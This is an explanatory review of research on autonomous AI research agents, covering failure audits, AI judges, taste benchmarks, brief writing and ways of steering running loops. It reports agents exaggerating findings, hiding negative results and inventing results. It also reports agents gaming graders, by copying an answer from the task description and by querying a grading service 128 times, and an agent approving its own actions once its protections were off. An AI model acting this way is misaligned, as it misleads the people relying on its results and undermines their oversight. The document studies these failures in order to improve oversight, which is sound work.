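A much larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked at what agents do about the problems they find. It turned published papers into 100 research tasks across seven scientific domains. In 70 of them, the agent was told what the field already believed and what remained unexplained, but got no feedback on whether it was getting closer to an answer. The other 30 had a measurable target, such as a published best result to beat. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, with about four hours per task, for a total of 800 runs.

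Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and grouped the failures they saw until no new kinds appeared. This gave 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the same files then looked for them in all 800 runs. On a sample of 50 runs, its labels agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These were the most common patterns:

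| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified a severe flaw in its own review and did not fix it | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew conclusions that its results did not support | 77.5% |
| Wrote code that differed from the method it described | 72.1% |
| Tested a model on its own synthetic output, or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Chose a measure that did not reflect the research question | 68.1% |

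Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of all the failures recorded, which fits the competent engineering in the shadow evaluations.

One agent compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network for predicting a building's heating and cooling load. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network's predictions were little better than always guessing the average. The agent wrote in its own review that the comparison was "uninterpretable", and still opened the abstract with the 22.4%. Retraining the network, or adding a basic comparison, would have taken little work.

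The instructions may have contributed to this pattern. In the open-ended tasks, the agent was instructed to finish by adding a review that named the report's weakest point, and to hedge its conclusion honestly, but it wasn't instructed to go back and redo the work. An agent could follow these instructions closely and still leave a serious flaw unfixed. The shadow evaluations are better evidence on this point, because those agents had days to act on their reviews and revised their papers many times.

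The percentages are probably less reliable than the examples. The judge was told to find 25 to 40 distinct issues in each run, and a program usually sent its analysis back if it listed too few, which could have inflated the counts. Fei and colleagues also have less confidence in labels that depend on judging an agent's reasoning, such as the one for leaving a known flaw in place. Nobody audited human research in the same way, so the study doesn't show how much worse the agents were than people. The judge found exaggerated or selective claims in 86 of the 100 runs with Opus 4.8, the model that wrote heavily hedged papers for Kirgis and colleagues. The two studies used different harnesses, time limits and judging methods, any of which could explain the contrast.

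The study doesn't show how much a feedback signal helps, because its counts combine the 70 open-ended tasks with the 30 that had a target. Even separate counts wouldn't give a fair comparison, since the two groups cover different mixes of fields and questions. The individual runs do suggest that agents go wrong differently with and without a target. Without one, an agent can build a test that it is bound to pass. One agent simulated 400 farmers selling through private buyers or cooperatives, and set the reliability of payment at 0.72 for the private buyers and 0.9 for the cooperatives. The gap it then reported between the two followed from its own settings.

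An agent told to raise a score can do so without doing the task. One agent was supposed to learn the solution to an equation from training data. Instead, it found the exact solution in the task's description and submitted that without reading the data. Another called the grading service 128 times to find the settings that scored best on the hidden test data. A score can therefore replace a person only if the agent has no easier way to raise it than doing the work.

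Better models reduced some problems more than others. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in only 3 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. But Opus 4.8 left a known flaw in place in 84 runs, and Qwen did so in 92. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so least often, in 60 runs, possibly because it found fewer flaws. Its self-reviews were superficial three times as often as those of Opus 4.8.

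Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could handle some of this without a person. If an agent writes that its result is uninterpretable, the harness could reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. It could also require the agent to compare the report with the files from the run, which often already contain evidence against a false claim. Neither measure helps when the agent has considered only one hypothesis, because the record contains no alternative to compare it with.

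## Whether a rubric or an AI judge can replace the person

A harness already does a little of a reviewer's work when it sends a report back until the agent has dealt with its own objections. If software can do the rest, then the fourth premise, that a person supplies what the loop lacks better than any substitute could, is false.

Karpathy argues that people should leave the loop, at least where the work can be scored. After months of tuning a small language model's training by hand, he let an agent take over for one night. The agent found adjustments he had overlooked, some of which affected one another. A systematic search can readily find such combinations, which people easily miss. "You have to remove yourself as the bottleneck," he says in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He also thinks that researchers at the large AI laboratories trust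 their own intuition too much.

But Karpathy doesn't expect the models' gains in coding and other easily checked work to carry over smoothly to other kinds of work. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he says. Anyone who wants to step out of the loop in softer work has to find a way for a computer to score it or get another model to judge it.

### Making research measurable

Some open research problems have a usable score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered. At 0, the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and at 1 it matches a model that learned from the correct answers. Anthropic reports that nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of research,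 well above the baseline that human researchers had tuned. The work cost about $18,000.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on small open models, and aimed to improve several safety benchmarks at once without losing much general ability. They succeeded with all ten. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents tested repeatedly, so their figure reflects a long search as well as the quality of their ideas. This still fits Karpathy's point, since a person can't test as many ideas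 in the same time.

A benchmark is a proxy, and agents might raise the score without fixing the behaviour. To check for this, Chen and colleagues tested the best methods on benchmarks the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods still worked. This is good evidence that several proxies, with a few held back for the end, can do most of a person's work in a run. However, people had already decided that these ten behaviours mattered and built tests for them, so the agents had no way to discover other problems that nobody had thought to measure.

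### How a loop runs on an AI judge

When work has no score, a developer can have a second model, called an *AI judge*, grade it. The judge usually uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for work that has no single right answer. Anthropic's post *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a loop with an AI judge, used first to design web pages and then to build whole applications. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, an older technique where one neural network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

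For a web page, the loop works like this:

1. The developer turns the question "is this design good?" into criteria that a model can grade. As *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet* summarises them, Anthropic's were design quality, originality, craft and functionality.
2. One agent, the generator, builds the page.
3. A separate agent, the evaluator, opens the page in a browser, tries it out and grades it on the criteria.
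4. If the grades fall below the pass mark, the evaluator explains what is wrong and the generator revises the page.
5. If the page passes, the loop stops or moves on to the next piece of work.

When the task is to build a whole application, a third agent first expands a request of a few sentences into a full specification. The generator then builds the application in stages, and the evaluator passes or fails each stage.

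The generator and evaluator are separate because agents grade their own work too generously. An Anthropic engineer found it much easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own output. The evaluator also needed examples of graded work to learn how strict to be.

A person's taste therefore still shapes this loop through the criteria, the example grades and the pass mark, but the person applies it once, before the run, instead of to each result. This saves work when the criteria are stable. But the developers whom Shankar and colleagues studied changed their criteria as they graded, and a judge with a fixed rubric would have kept applying the first version.

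### How AI judges fail

AI judges can have different preferences from the people they stand in for. In Prolific's autoresearch trial, the model that agreed most often with GPT-4's choices was not the one people ranked first. In Full Bleed's *A designer-annotated benchmark for judging AI graphic design*, two independent groups of five professional designers assessed pictures from four image generators on nine criteria, including typography, layout and colour harmony. The AI judges that most teams rely on did not agree with the designers. Using two groups lets the researchers check whether professionals agree with each other by more than chance. Without that agreement, there is no shared standard for a judge to match.

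A judge may also share the worker's blind spots, particularly if both are copies of one model. Even a judge with different training can't tell what the agent left out if it reads only the final report. The AI reviewer that accepted invented time limits from Greenblatt's agents might have caught them by looking at the instructions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined agents' papers with an existing AI reviewer and with reviewers that could see the files behind the papers. The reviewers with access to the files found three kinds of failure, and the paper concludes that the existing reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Giving the judge the code and logs takes little effort and helps, but it can't make the judge notice something it doesn't regard as a fault.

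Even a judge with small errors becomes less reliable when a loop optimises against it. Suppose the judge gives slightly too much credit for long explanations. This hardly matters if it grades one draft. But if the generator writes fifty drafts and the harness keeps the one with the highest grade, that draft will probably be long, because the harness selects for the judge's errors as well as the quality of the work. Feedback from the judge adds to the effect by showing the generator what earns a higher grade.

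Some models may also tend to optimize for an AI judge before the loop even starts. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a new model and doesn't measure how common the behaviour is, but it suggests that a stronger worker model could make an AI judge less useful. A sensible precaution is to keep one judge, or one person, out of the loop until the end, as Chen and colleagues did with benchmarks.

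### Choosing between research proposals

In direction-focused work, someone has to judge which line is worth following before there are results to grade. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make this choice as experienced AI safety researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

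Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement was 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and they limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts agree with the preferred answer in 77% of these. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

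The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. All the others scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, contrary to the rubric's instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%. Its overall score also rose from 48% to 60% when it could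 reason for longer. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

The researchers' taste was hard to pass on to models through a rubric or examples. Most models did better with the researchers' rubric than without any help, but adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some of them. The models' explanations suggested that many had picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning to judge a new proposal.

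The comparison with people favours human judgement, because the 92 pairs are ones in which a person was confident and saw a large difference. On the full set of pairs, before any discussion, a second expert was hardly a better guide than chance. A person is therefore most useful for rejecting a clearly worse direction, and much less useful for choosing between two that look about equally good. Both the researchers and the models judged quickly. The schedule gave each researcher about six minutes alone with each proposal and another four for discussion, and the models used at most a few thousand tokens.

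A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts because it had better judgement would score as low as one with worse judgement.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of agreement. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the findings. The test supplies the problem, so it covers only the other two abilities. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

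Jaffe and Sherburn measured experimental taste by how much computing is needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of experiments and a model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's taste. They recruited 24 experts for eight open-ended AI research tasks and compared the model with the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its real advantage could be small or very large.

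This advantage has grown quickly. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But measured by models' final scores, progress has continued at its earlier pace, doubling every 14.6 months. Recent models seem to have become much faster at reaching a good result without a similar improvement in their best results.

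The two studies appear to give opposite answers about whether AI has research taste, but they ask models to do different things.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| What the model gets | Two research proposals | A research problem and a computing budget |
| What it has to do | Predict which proposal an expert prefers | Design experiments and interpret them |
| Feedback along the way | None | The result of each experiment |
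| Standard for success | Agreement with a confident expert | Reaching the best expert's score with less computing |
| Best result | 60%, against an estimated 77% for people | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |

A model in TasteVal can choose a poor experiment, see the result and choose a better one, whereas in TASTE it gives a single verdict and never learns what the research would have shown. In TasteVal, someone has also already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer. A model could easily be good at working on a chosen problem and poor at deciding which problem deserves the effort. The studies also tested different models, since TASTE did not include Opus 5.5.

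*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found a similar split. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The agents did about as well as the human research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches, which is nearly the reverse of what Hall and Myers found. One possible reason is that the agents had to name an approach without trying it, while agents in TasteVal could learn from each attempt. The benchmark also scores proposals by how closely they resemble what people went on to do, so a good approach that nobody took would count against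 an agent.

These results support the fourth premise more strongly for choosing a problem than for working on one. They also don't suggest that an AI that scores well on TasteVal can replace researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), the research group Epoch AI draws on early results from another test, InnovationEval, and concludes that AI can't yet do so.

### Whether agents can acquire taste

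Some people expect the remaining gap to close. When Anthropic described its model Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful", a spokesperson told Axios, for *AI's taste test* (2026), that its work was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. On this definition, a company can train for taste by collecting practitioners' judgements and rewarding the model for matching them. However, the article was about the look and polish of work such as slides and documents, where practitioners can see the whole result at once.

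*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* makes a similar prediction about research. Its author once expected taste to be the hardest ability to automate, because the internet offers little training data for open-ended decisions and no reliable signal that a decision was right. That changed after Anthropic compared the next steps that models and researchers proposed in real research sessions. Opus 4.7's step was judged better than the researcher's in 50% of cases, and a Claude Mythos model's in 60%. But somebody had already chosen the project in each session, so the comparison is closer to what TasteVal measures than to choosing a project.

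The LessWrong agenda on direction-focused work argues for keeping people involved even if agents had all of a researcher's taste, because good researchers approach problems differently and even the best can drift from their goals during months of working alone. Few employers would hire a researcher and go a year without checking the work. One reader replied that departing from the goal can be the point of research.

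The reply is strong if the only aim is to discover something valuable, but weaker when someone needs an answer to a particular question. Suppose a company has to decide next month whether to release a model, and an agent testing the model for deception finds a more interesting problem in how models form memories. The agent may be right that the new problem matters more to science, but the company still has to make its decision. Whether the agent should switch to the new problem depends on what the company needs, and better scientific taste doesn't give the agent the authority to decide that.

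Baig and colleagues sorted the researchers' disagreements in the TASTE discussions by cause, which gives some idea of how many of them better judgement could remove. About a third came from misreading a proposal, finding it confusing or not knowing about earlier work, and a careful model could avoid most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Experiments could settle many of those, and the results from TasteVal suggest that agents are becoming good at running them.

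A further 21% came from researchers weighting a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success differently. More evidence wouldn't necessarily make them agree, because two people can accept all the same facts about a risky project and still disagree about whether it is worth four months of work. An agent can learn one researcher's weights or average those of several, but someone has to decide whose weights it should use.

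## Setting the direction before a run

Once someone has decided whose priorities count, they can write them into the brief. A brief for open-ended work can't include a test of success, but it can rule out many kinds of failure. It can settle six things:

- The purpose, meaning who will use the result and for what. This helps the agent with choices that the brief didn't foresee.
- The limits on time, money, sources and permitted actions.
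- Examples of good and bad work, with reasons. These convey standards that the writer can't turn into a rule, which is why Anthropic's evaluator needed graded samples.
- What the agent may not change, such as the question or the measure. Karpathy locks the file that contains the evaluation.
- What to report, including failed attempts and skipped parts. Greenblatt's agent usually admitted its omissions when he asked, and a brief can ask in advance.
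- When to stop, including when to give up. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing.

*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of almost 14 hours for which a person supplied a written research brief. The system kept the project's scope and each task's acceptance criteria in plain text files, which a person can edit at any time. A managing agent wrote the tasks for each stage only when that stage began, so that earlier findings could shape them.

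The project developed a fast way to reconstruct maps of sea temperature, and the agent also tested whether the method could forecast. It committed in advance to a rule that the forecasts had to beat three simple methods, one of which just repeats the latest value. They failed at all four time horizons, and the paper reports the idea as refuted. Fixing a rule before the results arrive leaves less room to exaggerate them. Even with the files, people steered the project four times, including once when the agent had completed a whole study on synthetic data and was told to go back and use real data. This was a single project with no comparison, so it shows that the arrangement can work but not how much the files helped.

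### What people leave out, and whether agents ask

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people omit when they ask an agent for a report based on published research. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent, and compared the first and last versions of each question that a researcher had reworded. The last version added information in 176 of 203 cases. In those 176 cases, 45% of the first versions lacked a limit on scope (such as a period or population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer (such as which things to compare).

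The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Removing the scope or the technical terms usually lowered the scores significantly, while removing preferences had less effect. Some drop was inevitable because the reports were always graded against the complete question. However, the citations supported the claims about as well as before. A vague brief can therefore produce a well-sourced report that answers a different question, and checking its references won't reveal this.

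An interview before the run, like Huntley's conversations about requirements, can fill these gaps. The agent questions the person, then writes up the answers as a brief for the person to correct. Someone who wants an interview will probably need to ask for one, because the agents that Wen, Dong and colleagues tested seldom started one themselves. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

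An interview only recovers what the person already knows. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) distinguishes the requirements a person has formed from refinements they would adopt if shown them. Someone who wants a picture of a pet but hasn't thought of a cat can't usefully answer "what type of pet?", but showing them a few pictures might help.

*AcCoRD* (2026) tested this difference with simulated shoppers and travellers. Some of their preferences were just unstated, such as a shoe size, while others emerged only when the agent mentioned something relevant. For example, a runner might not know that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist, but want them on hearing about them. The five models handled unstated preferences fairly well and emergent ones much worse. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in less than 30% of cases, and prompting models to think about what they didn't know made little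 difference. The simulated users were scripted not to reveal emergent preferences in response to direct questions, so the test can't show how common such preferences are among real people. For an interview, it suggests showing the person two short samples as well as asking a list of questions.

### Telling an agent where to search

A complete brief still has to affect what the agent does. Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (September 2026) tested this at Nokia Bell Labs in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, using a search tool for telecom faults. When engineers file a ticket about a network fault, the tool has to find documents about the same problem, including earlier solutions. The score was the share of tickets for which the top result was correct, so the task had an automatic check and only the method was open. The agents could change how the tool represented documents, which examples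 it learned from, and the model itself.

Without guidance on where to search, the agents mostly adjusted standard settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. The researchers then defined the search space. When several agents worked together, one team handled document representation, another training data, and a third the model and its settings. For a single agent, the researchers added variables to the code for choices about documents and data. This broadened the search, but the single agents mainly switched between the options provided and wrote little new code.

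Documentation had less effect. In some campaigns, the documentation described three techniques behind Nokia's best system: generating extra training data, combining several models, and re-ranking the first results. No agent tried any of them. Min and colleagues think adding the techniques to the search space might have worked, but they left them out to see what the agents would discover. Anyone writing a brief for exploratory work faces the same choice, since specifying an approach makes the agent more likely to try it but leaves less for the agent to find.

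The agents' best system put a correct document first for 34% of tickets, compared with 38% for Nokia's best system and 25% for an earlier system that combined several models. The agents' project took 10 weeks and the human one about 10 months, but the agents started with data, code and an evaluation that people had already prepared.

Instructions to "never stop" also proved unreliable. Agents stalled or repeated experiments, and a separate program that prompted them at intervals didn't solve the problem. The researchers replaced this arrangement with a short shell script like Huntley's, except that theirs reopens the same session each time the agent exits instead of starting a new one. This works better because the loop runs outside the model and continues even if the model loses track of an instruction or decides that it has finished. The script doesn't ensure that the next experiment is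 worthwhile, so someone still has to decide when to end the loop.

These findings come from one task and eight campaigns that often differed in several ways at once. The study gives no failure rates for the different loops, and newer models may make better use of documentation. Even so, it suggests putting whatever needs interpretation in the brief and having software enforce whatever it can, such as a spending limit or a ban on editing a file.

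Standing instructions, which apply to every run, raise the same issue. People usually add to them after a failure, as Huntley did when his agent wrote placeholder code. Min and colleagues also developed their documentation and controls by trial and error, with mixed results. For example, they told agents to make full use of the graphics processors, but the agents often didn't. If agents keep failing to follow a rule, it may need to become a check in the harness. Chen, Meng and colleagues point out that an agent could read the records of earlier runs and revise its own instructions, but they consider doing this without human oversight an unsolved problem. The evidence for adding a rule after each failure still comes mainly from practitioners' experience.

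### Editing the plan

A person can also ask the agent for a plan and correct it before work begins. Some tools, such as Magentic-UI, let people add, edit and delete the steps directly. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports that teams of agents often write plans at the wrong level of detail, so the agent carrying out a step has to guess what the step means.

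*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing in a controlled experiment with 248 people. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation, with an agent based on GPT-3.5. The experiment had four groups of 60 to 64 people. Two groups could edit the agent's plan and two had to accept it. Within each pair, one group could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan.

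The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with good ones. They rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. A judgement counted as correct if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. Where the two groups in a pair differed, the table gives both results as a range.

| Task | Agent's plan | Average after editing | Correct judgements by people who couldn't edit |
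|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–20% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% |
| Plan a trip | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

Editing the plans improved the worst one slightly but made the good ones worse. Across all six tasks, it lowered their average quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, and it didn't consistently improve the final results. Involving people in the planning also increased their mental effort and frustration and made them less confident in the plans.

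People trusted flawed plans almost as readily as good ones. Someone who trusted all six plans would have been right half the time, and the groups that couldn't edit the plans were right 50% and 51% of the time. The groups that could edit them did no better, averaging 50%.

In the currency task, a plausible plan hid a flaw. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, but participants had to remember it while reading a tidy, numbered plan that mentioned everything they had asked for. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that people trusted the plans because they seemed plausible, although they didn't compare tidy plans with messy ones. Good plans didn't guarantee success either.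 The agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was rated 5.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the participants worked on other people's tasks, which had known correct answers. People planning their own research know its purpose better than the participants knew the purpose of their tasks, but they have no correct plan to compare with the agent's. To judge the agent's plan, it may help to ask what the agent will do at each step and what result would make it change the plan.

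*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 13 people from an industry research lab as they repaired plans drawn as diagrams. Ten preferred to clean up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. Editing by hand gave them the most control but took the most effort. Asking the model to rewrite the whole plan was easy but felt to them like rolling dice. Many preferred a middle option, in which the model split or merged the steps they selected. As the sessions went on, tired participants began to accept plausible results without checking them.

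In a separate test on maths problems, the team had a model repair damaged plans from written feedback. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the result led to the right answer 84% of the time. This fell to 66% when it saw the whole plan but rewrote only the selected part, and to 55% when it saw only that part. The narrower edits left the other steps intact, but the new part often didn't fit them. The whole plan is therefore worth checking again after one step changes.

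### When people change their criteria

The main limit on setting direction in advance is that people revise their criteria once they see results, which is called criteria drift. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, five of the nine developers reinterpreted their existing criteria and also added new ones when they saw a new kind of bad output. One developer began to wonder whether a rule against hashtags should still allow "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another gave some outputs bad grades only to be consistent with earlier grades.

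The study was small, and each developer spent about an hour on one kind of task. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) ran a larger test with 63 researchers at Duke University, reported in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. Each researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one written by people, then repeated the exercise, typically about three weeks later. The AI ideas could change between rounds, but the human idea stayed the same, and the researchers didn't know it would return.

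The two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The second rating was on average 0.44 points higher out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a decrease of 0.12 to an increase of 1.01. The importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues call the result drift, but people applying stable criteria inconsistently could also produce it. The result is better evidence that a single rating is an unreliable target than that the researchers' values changed.

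An unreliable target still affects a loop. Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI judge to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the gain disappeared when the team adjusted for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. The adjusted estimate was still consistent with a modest gain or loss. Anyone who tunes a judge this way can include a few unchanged examples in each round to check whether the work has improved or the grading has become more generous.

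Using a result may also change how people see it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again after a related activity, such as booking a trip. Trust changed most clearly and usually fell, which participants often attributed to having checked the answer elsewhere. But with so few people and six qualities to rate, one result at p = 0.045 could easily be chance.

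### A vague brief, rewritten

Suppose a manager asks an agent to "write a report on whether a four-day week works". The request leaves out all three kinds of information that Wen, Dong and colleagues identified. Even the main term is ambiguous, since a four-day week can mean fewer hours or the same hours in fewer days. This version gives the agent much more to act on:

| Part of the brief | Instruction |
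|---|---|
| Purpose | Help me decide whether to run a six-month trial in a customer support team of 60. |
| Terms | A four-day week means about 32 hours for full pay. Exclude schedules that fit 40 hours into four days. |
| Scope | Use studies published since 2015. Give priority to teams that must cover fixed opening hours. |
| Examples | I have attached two old reports. The first is good because it explains what would change its conclusion. The second is bad because it counts studies without judging them. |
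| Do not change | Keep the question and the definition above. If the evidence suggests a better question, propose it separately. |
| Report | For each main claim, give the study, its size and what it compared. List failed searches and anything you skipped. |
| Stop | Stop after 40 relevant studies or six hours. If fewer than five studies fit, tell me and don't widen the search. |
| **Still unspecified** | **I don't yet know which benefits would justify which costs. After ten studies, show me two one-page outlines that emphasise different findings, then wait.** |

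Software can enforce the six-hour limit and check the publication dates. An AI judge could probably check that each main claim includes the requested details. The last row needs the manager's judgment, and the manager may not think about weekend cover until an outline mentions it. Asking for "the most important findings" would only hide the missing criterion, because the agent would have to decide what was important to this team. The outlines give the manager something to react to while changing direction is still easy.

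## Changing the direction of a running loop

The manager who asked for two outlines of the four-day-week report will probably want to change something after reading them. By then the agent has read ten studies and has notes, a search history and a partial argument, and the manager would like to keep most of this work. The harness has to deliver the change when the agent can use it, and the agent has to revise its earlier work to match.

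### How a change gets into the loop

The simplest method is a queue, in which the harness holds a person's message until the current action ends and then adds it to the context. If the action is a click in a browser, the delay is a second or two, but an agent waiting for a six-hour training run may not read the message until the run ends.

Queues work less well when one agent has delegated work to others. In the sea-temperature project that Chen, Meng and colleagues describe, each worker agent gets a self-contained brief and can't see the rest of the project. A message to the managing agent doesn't change what the workers are doing, so the harness has separate commands to send a worker a follow-up and to stop it early.

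Other methods interfere more with the run, and each has its own way of leaving things lost or half done.

| Method | What the harness does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Adds the message after the current action | The agent finishes an action the person no longer wants |
| Pause | Stops before the next action and saves the agent's state | A job with several steps stays half done, such as a booking without a payment |
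| Resume | Loads the saved state and continues | Prices, logins or files have changed in the meantime |
| Return | Restores an earlier state and continues from there | Useful later work disappears, but emails and orders remain sent |
| Branch | Copies the state and runs two versions | The cost roughly doubles, and both copies may change the same account |

A running loop's state consists of the agent's context and the changes the agent has made in the world. The harness can save the context as text, and version control can restore files, but neither can unsend an email. Returning to an earlier point requires restoring both parts together. If someone restores the files but not the context, the agent may rely on work that no longer exists.

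### Pausing and resuming in SemaClaw

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe an open-source framework for personal agents with a component called PermissionBridge, which handles pauses like this:

1. The agent proposes an action that needs consent, or asks the person a question.
2. The harness stops before the action. For a proposed action, it saves the tool's name, the details and the agent's reason. Each request gets its own ID.
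3. The request appears in the person's Telegram chat or on a web page.
4. The person approves, refuses or changes the action, or answers the question.
5. PermissionBridge uses the ID to send the reply to the right agent, which continues from where it stopped. After a refusal, the agent gets a message that it can take into account.

Several agents can wait at once without mixing up their replies. Sessions have a time limit, but any activity by the user extends it. The agent pauses before it acts, so the action can't be half done, but the saved request can go out of date. An agent that asks on Friday to buy a ticket for £80 may get approval on Monday, when the ticket costs £120, so it should check the price again before paying.

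PermissionBridge pauses only when the agent reaches one of these points. Someone who notices a mistake between pauses needs another way to stop the run.

In a long run, an agent can also lose a correction it has already read. When the conversation approaches the model's context limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, which SemaClaw does at 75% of the limit. Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary can drop a constraint the user gave early on, and that the agent then continues with no sign that anything is missing. To reduce this risk, SemaClaw adds its standing rules and unfinished to-do items back after each summary.

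A correction that exists only in the chat is lost if the summary leaves it out. SemaClaw's summaries are also less reliable for preferences than for code, because its developers wrote the summarising instructions mainly for coding. Someone steering a long run should therefore put the change in a file that the agent rereads, as Pocock does with the to-do list.

### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets a person intervene at almost every stage of a task. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, divides the work among agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It can also assign a step to the person, as it would to any other member of the team.

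If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question before writing a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The person can edit the plan directly or by sending a message, and nothing runs until they accept it. During the run, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If it writes a new plan, it needs the person's approval again.

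The agent's web browser appears next to the chat, and the person can take it over at any time, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle or solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. The interface shows a reminder to tell the agent what they changed before it resumes, since it might otherwise rely on outdated information about the page.

The agent can also ask the person for help, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. The developers arrived at this wording by using the system informally, because they had no data on when a question is worth the interruption.

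Before each action, a separate check decides whether the person has to approve it. Scrolling never needs approval, while uploading a file always does. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. The default protections also keep the agent away from the user's own files and logins. The developers tried 24 attacks against these protections, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent, and none worked. When they turned the protections off, they could get the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

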